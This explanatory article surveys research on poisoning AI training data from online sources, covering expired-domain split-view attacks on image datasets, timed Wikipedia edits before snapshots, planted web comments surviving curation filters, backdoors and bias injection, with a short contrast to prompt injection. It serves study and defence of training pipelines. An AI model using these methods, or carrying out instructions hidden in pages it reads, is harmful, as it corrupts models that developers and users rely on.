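# Poisoning AI models through the online data they learn from

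## What is data poisoning through online sources, and why is it called a supply-chain attack?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the examples in the training data. Anyone who can supply or change some of those examples can therefore influence the result. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Two years later, others trained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail, and it began to reject ordinary mail as well.

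Those systems were small and specialised. A large language model, the kind of model behind most chatbots, needs far more text than any staff could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers take most of this text from websites they do not run. An attacker may therefore be able to influence a model by changing a page that the developer will collect later, without breaking into the developer's computers. The training-data supply chain consists of the people and systems that data passes through between its author and the training run.

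### From a web page to a training run

Suppose a hobbyist runs a small website that reviews camping stoves, with a comment section under each review. The hobbyist can rewrite any page at any time, and so can the hosting company or anyone who breaks into the site. If the hobbyist forgets to renew the domain name, a stranger can buy it and decide what every old address on the site returns. Readers can only add comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested commenting on private copies of WordPress, the platform behind most of the comment sections they found, and the default settings let them post without logging in. At this stage, only the hobbyist checks the content, and he or she may or may not moderate the comments.

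Next, a program called a crawler follows links across the web and stores the pages it fetches. Many public training sets start from the same archive of such pages, Common Crawl. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away or block them, but nobody at this stage checks the claims on the pages that remain. The stored copy is a snapshot of the stove review as the server returned it that day, so it stays the same even if the hobbyist later edits or deletes the page.

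A curator then turns the archive into a dataset using a curation pipeline. Software extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, discards pages that break rules about length or repetition, and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines also use a classifier to score quality. These steps remove many pages. The inclusion probability is the chance that text planted on a page reaches the final training set.

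None of these steps tests whether a statement is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the output of tools that serve junk or deliberately faulty material to crawlers through four public pipelines. They concluded that the pipelines keep documents based on their format and do not check whether the content is correct. One of their samples was a fluent baseball report about a team that does not exist. Graf and colleagues add that the filters work on whole documents, so a false comment about one stove is kept or removed along with the review above it. Both studies used public pipelines, and commercial developers may run stricter ones in private.

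Finally, the developer downloads the dataset, often with a tool that a third party maintains, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). If the curator distributes the text itself, the developer receives what the curator stored. If the curator distributes only a list of addresses, the tool downloads whatever is on the hobbyist's site at that point, perhaps years later. The developer can filter the data again before training. After training, the review remains only as a slight effect on billions of weights, and nobody can delete it the way they would delete a file.

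### The comparison with software

In a software supply-chain attack, someone alters a component upstream, and the victim then installs it from the usual source in the usual way. Some of these attacks use expired domains. Carlini and colleagues recall cases in which websites still imported JavaScript from such domains, and attackers used them to serve malware or steal data. An attacker can do much the same to a training dataset by buying an expired domain that the dataset still links to. This is one form of split-view poisoning, in which the content at a web address changes after a dataset lists the address and before a developer downloads the content.

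Vassilev and colleagues have a broader reason for classing data poisoning as a supply-chain attack. AI relies on other people's components, as other software does, but it also relies on collected data, ready-made models and plug-ins. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged models, says it is impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and outside models it uses. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, puts the responsibility on those who train and fine-tune models. It also warns that the damage can pass from a compromised model to others built on it.

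The comparison with software supply chains is imperfect because web pages are harder to verify than software packages. A software publisher can release a package with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The buyer can then check that the copy received is the copy released. A web page has no release version, and its owner may edit it for good reasons. NSA observes that freely crawled pages have no original trusted copy to which anyone could attach a hash. The remaining option is to check provenance, the record of where data came from and who has handled it, but hardly any such record exists for an anonymous comment under a stove review.

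Poisoning is also less certain to work than malicious software. A malicious program runs as its author wrote it, whereas a poisoned document is one among a great many and can only shift the model's weights slightly, so the attacker cannot be sure that it will reach the training data or have the intended effect. But poisoning is harder to repair. A company can replace a bad software package, while Graf and colleagues note that undoing poison from the first stage of training may require retraining the model from scratch.

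### Stages of training and aims of attack

That first stage, pretraining, is also the largest. The model processes text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each next token. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning it on written examples of good answers. They then use preference training, which adjusts the weights using comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Post-training uses much less data, and that data is more carefully prepared, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may gather it from many outside contributors, so it can be poisoned too.

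The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model perform worse for everyone, as with the spam filter that began to reject ordinary mail. Developers can usually notice this damage easily because the model scores lower on their standard accuracy tests.

A backdoor is harder to detect because it is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or a phrase. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that lets an attacker through whenever the traffic carries a hidden mark. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so they do not reveal the backdoor to the developer.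 To use the backdoor, somebody also has to present the trigger to the finished model.

Poisoning can also change what a model asserts or recommends without any trigger. Graf and colleagues trained small models on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two names were swapped. An attacker would use this kind of poisoning to influence the model's users, who ask ordinary questions and get biased answers. The model's accuracy need not fall, and there is no unusual input to discover. Such an attack is also hard to distinguish from ordinary promotion, since companies and their admirers already post favourable comments.

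The aims can overlap. For example, an attack that makes a model answer with nonsense whenever a certain phrase occurs uses a backdoor to do damage. Researchers report two measures for all of these attacks. The poison rate is the 
share of the training data that is poisoned, which may be counted in documents or in tokens. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker wanted.

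### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model describes what researchers assume an attacker can do. In poisoning through online sources, the attacker can write to a public source that the model learns from, but has no access to the developer's code, staff, weights or stored data.

Carlini and colleagues state this formally for a dataset *D* that comes from *N* web addresses. The attacker controls what a small subset of those addresses returns, so the developer downloads a different dataset, *D′*. The attack succeeds if the difference is large enough for a model trained on *D′* to give the attacker's preferred output on some chosen input. Everyone else behaves honestly. The attacker knows which addresses are in the dataset, because the curator publishes them, but cannot add or remove any, and cannot change the captions or labels that the curator stored with them. The attack relies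 mainly on two further assumptions, that developers do not compare what they download with what the curator originally saw, and that moderators of a site such as Wikipedia need some time to notice a bad edit.

Graf and colleagues assume the attacker knows less. This attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit, so they must spread text over many sites and accept that most of it will be lost. But they can test the text in advance on filters released by open projects, so openness about a pipeline helps attackers as well as reviewers.

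These assumptions leave out the employee who tampers with a dataset, the intruder who reaches the developer's storage, and the supplier who publishes a sabotaged model. Such attacks are possible, but they require more access than most people have, while posting a comment or editing a public page requires almost none.

### Four connections to online data

What an altered page does to a model depends on how and when the page's content reaches it.

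Some datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. Publishers of such lists don't copy the images partly because of their size, which for LAION-5B would be several hundred terabytes, and partly because of copyright and privacy. Each developer downloads the images separately, so two developers who use the same list can train on different data.

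Other datasets are periodic snapshots. Wikipedia publishes a copy of itself twice a month, and everyone who downloads it gets any bad edit that was live when the page was copied. An attacker who knows the timetable can make an edit just before then, which is called frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia has volunteers who look for vandalism, but the NSA warns that a general crawl of the web has no trusted curator to catch malicious edits.

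Continual learning means repeatedly updating a deployed model on new data, which operators do because the world drifts away from the old training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors for industrial plants that operators retrain on sensor readings from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector miss a real attack later. The NSA advises operators to suspect an attacker when changes are abrupt and ordinary drift when they are slow, but this rule of thumb would miss an attacker who shifts the model gradually.

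With retrieval, the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Altering one of these documents is not, strictly speaking, data poisoning, because the model's weights do not change. Retrieval belongs in the comparison because the same page can be training data for one model and a retrieved document for another.

| Connection | What an alteration changes | How long it lasts |
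|---|---|---|
| List of addresses | The copy of each developer who downloads while the altered content is up | As long as that copy and the models trained on it remain in use, even if the page reverts |
| Periodic snapshot | The archived copy that every user of the snapshot receives | As long as developers train on that snapshot or use the resulting models, even if editors correct the live page |
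| Continual learning | The next update of a model already in use | Until later data outweighs it or the operator restores an earlier version |
| Retrieval | Answers to questions for which the system fetches the page | Until someone corrects the page and the system fetches the new version, or stops using the page |

For the first two connections, later training may weaken the effect without anyone having noticed it.

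### Prompt injection and evasion

Prompt injection also uses doctored text, but it targets a finished model and leaves the weights unchanged. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while in use, such as a web page, and an assistant that opens the page may carry them out. This is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes text that it should only have stored. A comment under the stove review could be poison, if it contains a false claim that enters a training set, or a prompt injection, if it hides a command that a shopping assistant reads. A false claim that an assistant only retrieves and repeats is misinformation, but it is neither poisoning nor prompt injection.

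Evasion also leaves the training data alone. The attacker crafts an input that a finished model misreads, such as a stop sign altered slightly so that an image classifier reports a speed limit. Unlike a backdoor, which someone plants in the model, evasion exploits mistakes the model already makes. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Reese and colleagues found that models trained on clean data often learn exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and they call these "natural" trojans. A strange response to a strange input therefore doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

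## How can an outsider change data that a developer will later download?

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data does to a model, most of which assumed that the attacker could already put examples into the training set. Carlini and colleagues, who presented their work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, found that an outsider could do this by buying web addresses that an image dataset lists or by editing Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy of the site is made. They estimated the cost and reach of both attacks without poisoning any public data.

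### Buying a lapsed domain

The simplest form of split-view poisoning is to buy an expired domain that a dataset still links to. Domains often lapse because their holders pay only for short leases. The new owner can replace the pictures at the linked addresses and leave the replacements up for as long as they keep the domain, so they don't need to know when the next developer will download the dataset.

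The captions stay as they were, but an attacker can read them before buying anything and choose domains whose pictures have suitable ones.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten image datasets was for sale in this way. They looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They kept the expired domains that a registrar was selling and left out those that squatters held for resale, since buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They ranked the remaining domains by the number of images per dollar and added up what $1,000 would buy. The table gives the results for seven of the datasets; the last two columns are minimums.

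| Dataset | Release | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
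| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because their domains have had longer to lapse. But when the researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed before the list was released. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by downloading a dataset as soon as it appears.

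The paper's best-known figure is about $60 a year, which at July 2023 prices would have let an attacker control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is roughly 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. Earlier experiments had often poisoned models of this kind with about 0.01% of the training data, although the attacker in those experiments could also write the captions.

### Counting the downloads

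Buying a domain helps an attacker only if people are still downloading the dataset. To find out how many were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests that arrived. Their server answered every image request with an error, so people downloading the dataset lost no images they would otherwise have received.

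About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images they controlled, including images from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for listed images. Most of these visitors requested the images in the same order as the dataset's list. That order is random, so they were almost certainly downloading from the list. About 77% of the traffic also carried the default label of img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets.

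By this count, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The rate of downloads is unclear because the paper gives the logging period as twelve months in its method and six in its results. The total is probably too low, because it leaves out anyone who spreads a download over several internet addresses or downloads only part of a dataset. Partial downloads are common for the largest datasets, which people mostly use to build smaller ones. However, the logs cannot show whether anyone used the images to train a model.

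### What a thousand replaced pictures did

The researchers also tested whether an attacker who controls some pictures but no captions can change a model. They used CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned pictures. It turns each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers, and training brings the numbers for a picture close to those for its caption. A user can then classify a new picture by comparing it with several possible labels and choosing the closest. Other software also uses these comparisons. For instance, the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that blocks a picture if CLIP places it too close to any of a set of forbidden concepts.

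In one attack, Carlini and colleagues chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each found 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on buyable domains. They replaced all 1,000 with a single unrelated picture, different for each label, so that training repeatedly paired that picture with captions containing the label. They also paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that the dataset's own labels marked as unsafe, to see whether the safety filter would block the pictures. The domains needed for either attack would have cost less than $1,000. The researchers made all the changes in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained one model on it.

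The attack on labels worked for 60% of the chosen pictures. The attack on the safety filter had a success rate above 90% according to the paper's main text, and of 90% according to its appendix.

The poison rate usually quoted for these results is 0.00025% (1,000 images out of about 400 million), but that covers only one target. The model learned from all twenty attacks at once, so about 0.005% of its training data was poisoned. Nobody trained a model with just 1,000 replaced images in it, although each attack relied only on its own 1,000.

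The attacker also gets the model to misread just one picture, selected in advance, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would misread apples or unsafe images in general. The experiment skipped the download, so every replacement reached the training data, whereas a real developer might lose some to failed requests or to a filter that removes pictures that don't match their captions. In other respects the test was harder than earlier ones, which used datasets of about three million images and let the attacker choose the captions.

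### The search for earlier attacks

Domains had been lapsing for years, so someone might already have exploited them. To check, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed.

A check of Conceptual Captions 3M compared the images now online with the originals. Among domains with more than ten images, it found one whose images had changed. That domain belonged to a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which flagged any difference between the files, found two more domains. In both cases, the owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the images had only been re-encoded.

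The search of LAION-400M also found no attack, but it is weaker evidence. Nobody had kept the original images, so the researchers had to compare the numbers that CLIP had computed for them with those for the current images. By that measure, about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed by August 2022, nine months after the earliest version they examined. With so much harmless change, a malicious replacement would be hard to spot. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images, including the 700 with the most. Their method would also miss a break-in at a site whose owner had not changed, or a picture altered so slightly that CLIP rates it as the same. It would be reasonable to conclude that nobody had attacked Conceptual Captions 3M on a large scale through bought domains, but the check on LAION-400M cannot rule out a small attack.

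### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will rarely be live when somebody copies the page. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker times the edit to go live just before the page is copied.

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site, and offers them snapshots instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied the procedure in 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel for nearly a day, each copying its share of the articles in order of ID number. Wikimedia published the starting time, and the pace hardly varied between snapshots, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot would probably be copied about five hours into the next.

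The snapshots did not state when each article was copied, but Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit. The researchers checked which edits a snapshot included and which were made just too late, and used these to reconstruct the copying time to within 27 minutes on average. Their predictions for the next snapshot were mostly within 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed in the same way. Given both errors, an attacker could expect to predict the true time to within about an hour.

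Whether an hour is close enough depends on how long a bad edit survives. The researchers estimated this from past edits because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia themselves. They picked out every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 whose comment marked it as a reversal, and assumed that it undid the edit immediately before it. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after the preceding edit.

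An attacker can fail in either direction. If the edit is too early, a volunteer removes it before the copy. If it is too late, the program has already copied the page and the edit has to last until the next snapshot. Since the predicted time is only approximate, the attacker has to edit somewhat early to be safe, and this gives the volunteers more time. Carlini and colleagues expressed the trade-off as a formula:

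*A(a)* = the average, over all articles, of *B* × *S*

Here *a* is the attacker's adjustment to the predicted time. For each article, *B* is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after, and *S* is the probability that the edit is still there when the copy is made. The researchers tried many values of *a*, and the best gave an average of 0.065, or 6.5% of English articles.

This is much lower than 32% because they assumed the worst for the attacker wherever they were unsure. They knew only an interval within which each article was copied, so they counted an edit as a success only if it was made before the interval began and survived until it ended.

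The researchers did not expect anyone to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Their estimate does not account for the site's limits on how fast people can edit or its blocking of vandals' addresses. They also chose the best value of *a* with hindsight, although they thought an attacker could find a good one from past snapshots. On the other hand, the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and a determined vandal could repeat an edit after each reversal. The figure is most useful to someone who cares about a few particular articles. A single attempt to poison one of them has, on average, about a one in fifteen chance of getting into a given snapshot.

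For 35 other languages, the same calculation gave rates between 0.95% and 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of these editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict the copying times more accurately. Some very small editions had low rates, partly because their edits are rare, which makes the intervals wide and leads the cautious method to count few successes. The researchers warned that bans and rate limits make the highest figures unlikely in these languages too. They had also compiled by hand the lists of words that mark a reversal, though they were not active contributors to any edition.

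Models for languages other than English often depend more on Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train the English version of the language model BERT, and the multilingual version was trained entirely on 104 Wikipedia editions. In the Pile, a larger and more varied English dataset, Wikipedia supplied only 1.5%. A bad edit in a small edition may be more likely to enter a snapshot, and it may also make up a larger share of the training data in that language.

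### Image datasets since 2023

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but complained that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks. Three more datasets had appeared without them after the paper's first version came out. By the final version, the maintainers of six datasets had added cryptographic hashes of the images, and img2dataset had a new option to check them. I consider this a real improvement, but only for developers who turn the check on.

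LAION-5B, the most prominent of these collections, then changed for an unrelated reason. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and the German non-profit LAION withdrew it. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, LAION removed 2,236 links, and the new version has 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

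The new version is still a list of addresses. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, each entry holds a hash of the image file and the address where LAION found it. LAION's *Questions, answered* tells researchers to download the images themselves and suggests using img2dataset. LAION was therefore still distributing the dataset in 2026 in the way that makes split-view poisoning possible, although developers who check the hashes can detect it.

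People still download the list. In May 2026, LAION's page for the safer English-language part showed 1,781 downloads in the previous month, and users had to share their contact details to get access. This tells LAION who has the list, but it doesn't stop an attacker from buying lapsed domains in it. LAION last updated the files in July 2024, and many of the addresses are older than that. If domains have kept lapsing as they did before 2022, an attacker could probably buy enough of them to control a larger share of the pictures than Carlini and colleagues found. Their $60 estimate is out of date, and the price today could be higher or lower.

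### Wikipedia's snapshots since 2023

Wikimedia has changed its procedure more. In January 2026 it ended the mid-month snapshot and began publishing a new kind of export alongside the old one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. An attacker now has one scheduled snapshot a month to target instead of two.

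Wikimedia now collects changes in a central table and writes the new export's files from there, instead of going through the live articles one by one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a table of every page's current version, which the foundation updates once a day. Staff found that about 99.6% of one day's changes in August 2025 had reached the related table of past versions within 24 hours, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review*.

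This probably makes the old method of prediction useless for the new files, because the time that matters is now when an edit enters the table, not when a program reaches the article. The new files may still be vulnerable. The export starts on the 1st of each month, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* mentions neither of the two measures that Carlini and colleagues had recommended, a random order and a waiting period in which volunteers could correct the text before release. If all pages share roughly the same cut-off, an attacker might even find it easier to time an edit than in 2022, when each article had its own. The design alone doesn't show whether timing is easier, and the estimate of 6.5% does not apply to the new files.

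The old procedure still exists too. Wikimedia has marked its full exports as deprecated, but in the discussion of the January decision, a developer said there was no plan to remove the older file containing the articles, which several users still rely on. In August 2026, Wikimedia still offered the old snapshots on its downloads page, with a note recommending the new ones.

Some developers may not use either. Wikimedia runs a commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, that supplies regularly updated snapshots and individual articles on demand. An outsider cannot use the public schedule to find out when a company fetches articles this way, but the company may receive an edit before a volunteer has seen it.

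## How much planted content gets through crawling and filtering?

Text on a public page has to pass several stages before a model learns from it, and most pages fail one of them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model whose developers publish their data and methods, gives the counts for one dataset, Dolma 3. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and spam, and a filter for English, cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion went into the final training mix, about one in 80 of those crawled.

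A typical page has better odds than that, because crawlers fetch the same pages repeatedly and many of the discarded documents were copies of ones that stayed. When the software found several near-identical copies, it kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a comment added after the first crawl can still enter the dataset.

Because so much archived text never reaches a model's training data, finding a page in the archive is weak evidence that a model learned from it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, tested whether Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B could continue archived propaganda articles word for word from their opening sentences. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost perfectly. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. The researchers could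 not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. That doesn't prove that Meta had filtered the pages out, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it word for word.

### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues put a number on these losses with a method they call HALFLIFE. It estimates the inclusion probability for one way of planting text and one curation pipeline:

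*P(included)* = *P(page accepts outside content)* × *P(content is captured)* × *P(page is not filtered out)*

The three factors can be multiplied because each applies only to the pages that passed the previous stage. The capture rate, for example, covers only pages that accept outside content.

To estimate the factors for public comments, the researchers took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced existing comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with the tool that the makers of Dolma 3 use, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

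The pages then went through three of Dolma 3's filters. 28.8% passed the rules on blocked addresses, length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the pages left after that scored high enough on a quality classifier. Together, the three filters kept 5.5% of the pages, so the whole calculation is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. By either figure, between one and two pages in a thousand would carry a planted comment into the training data.

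Graf and colleagues set the attacker's goal at 250 surviving documents, because that many were enough to plant backdoors in language models in an earlier experiment. At a survival rate of 0.13%, the attacker would need to attempt roughly 190,000 placements. The table shows how many of that number of randomly chosen pages remain after each stage.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
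|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Extracted text contains the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes the rules on format and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the tests for English | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts therefore end at a page with nowhere to comment, and the number of comments posted would be closer to 6,500. The tests for English also have little to do with quality, so a developer who trains on many languages would keep some of the pages that fail them.

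The wording of a comment seems to matter much less than the page it is on. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but survival did not significantly improve. One would expect this, because the filters score a whole document, and a comment of about 40 words is usually a small part of it.

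### Who can post a comment

The 3.4% counts pages where the researchers detected a comment system, whether or not a stranger could use it. Their separate count of comment platforms covers 372,883 pages, of which only 84,429 (23%) had a form that accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents through would take more than 800,000 attempts. An attacker willing to register accounts would do better. The researchers say that between 100,000 and a million pages would be enough even if the true probability is lower than they estimated, and they consider that volume feasible with automated commenting.

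They also compare their result of 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which the makers of Dolma 3 drew their training mix. I would not rely on this comparison to conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of filtered documents. An attacker would also reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in the crawl that has a comment system.

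### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that almost nothing an advertiser writes in a programmatic advertisement, which an ad network chooses by auction while the page is loading, could reach a text dataset. Advertisements would otherwise seem an even easier way to put text on other people's pages, because anyone can buy them and the site owner does not usually approve each one.

A comment is normally part of the HTML, the page's source code, that the server sends to every visitor. For a programmatic advertisement, the HTML contains an empty slot and a script that the visitor's browser has to run to fill the slot. Common Crawl stores the HTML without running scripts. Among more than a million ad slots in its archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders, nearly all the rest were fragments that the researchers couldn't classify, and none was a text advertisement.

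Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, which the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained text, none of it written by an advertiser. About two thirds of that text was topic links that Google shows when it has no advertisement to place, and the rest was stray program code. The tests left out sponsored articles and banners that site owners insert themselves, some of which would appear in the HTML like any other text.

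Some propaganda has also stayed out of models by accident, because the sites that publish it load their articles with scripts. DFRLab checked several archived pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media through networks of websites, and found no article text in any of them. But Glassbridge sites also host paid press releases as ordinary HTML. Llama 3.1 405B reproduced one of these releases, about a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, almost word for word.

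### How far the estimate can be trusted

Graf and colleagues didn't post planted comments on real websites for HALFLIFE, because live tests could have harmed site owners and other people's models. Apart from using private copies of WordPress, they only edited stored pages. A stored page doesn't show whether the server runs a spam filter, limits how often a visitor can post or holds new comments for approval. All these controls would reduce the first factor, but the paper doesn't measure them. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. A real attacker would need the crawler to return after the comment went up and before a moderator took it down.

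The study uses Common Crawl as a proxy for large AI companies' private crawlers, which may visit different sites, return more often or run scripts. All the survival rates come from the pipeline behind Dolma 3. The researchers acknowledge that other pipelines may give different results, and there is good evidence that they would.

Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same Common Crawl pages through three popular text extractors and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. A page's chance of inclusion, if measured with one extractor, may therefore be wrong for a developer who uses another. Li and colleagues recommend combining the output of several extractors, which gave them up to 71% more training text. If developers follow that advice, a page with a planted comment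 will have several chances to pass the filters.

The choice of text extractor especially affects comments. Resiliparse, the extractor in the HALFLIFE tests, has a setting that determines whether it treats comment sections as main content. Trafilatura, the extractor used for the FineWeb dataset, can also include or exclude comments. The capture rate of 71.9% therefore depends partly on a setting that any developer can change.

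### Filtering deliberately bad pages

Zhang and colleagues tested the output of three tools that people run in protest against AI companies. Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The researchers collected or generated about 2,000 samples from each tool. They ran the text through reproductions of the pipelines behind the datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and the code through a reproduction of the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a programming model. They did the same with ordinary unfiltered web pages and source files.

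Three human annotators read 322 samples of Poison Fountain material and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples.

StarCoder2's filters kept 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Of the samples that annotators had checked and that passed the filters, 65.2% had errors, so filtering had barely improved the collection. But StarCoder2 learned from code repositories rather than web pages, so this result matters only if somebody uploads the code to a public repository.

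Results for text varied far more:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's filters less often than ordinary English web pages did, and survived C4's about equally often. Among ordinary pages that passed the language test, 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived C4's. Two of the three pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary pages in all languages, but only 28.1% of those pages were in English, and the pipelines discard the rest for their language. The DCLM-baseline results reveal little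 about how Poison Fountain compares with ordinary text, because that pipeline also rejected nearly 99% of a sample from FineWeb, which other filters had already approved.

Most Poison Fountain text looks like technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters removed it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals, and it removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. Quality classifiers were no better at spotting errors. DCLM-baseline's classifier, applied on its own, passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages.

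Tarpit pages mostly failed, also because of their format. Iocaine produces titles and links with hardly any prose. Nepenthes strings together words that tend to follow one another in real writing, and each pipeline caught its pages at a different stage. But 69.1% of the archived pages from a third tarpit, built by a blogger, passed FineWeb's filters. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt its page layout and filled it with their own nonsense. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% after the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

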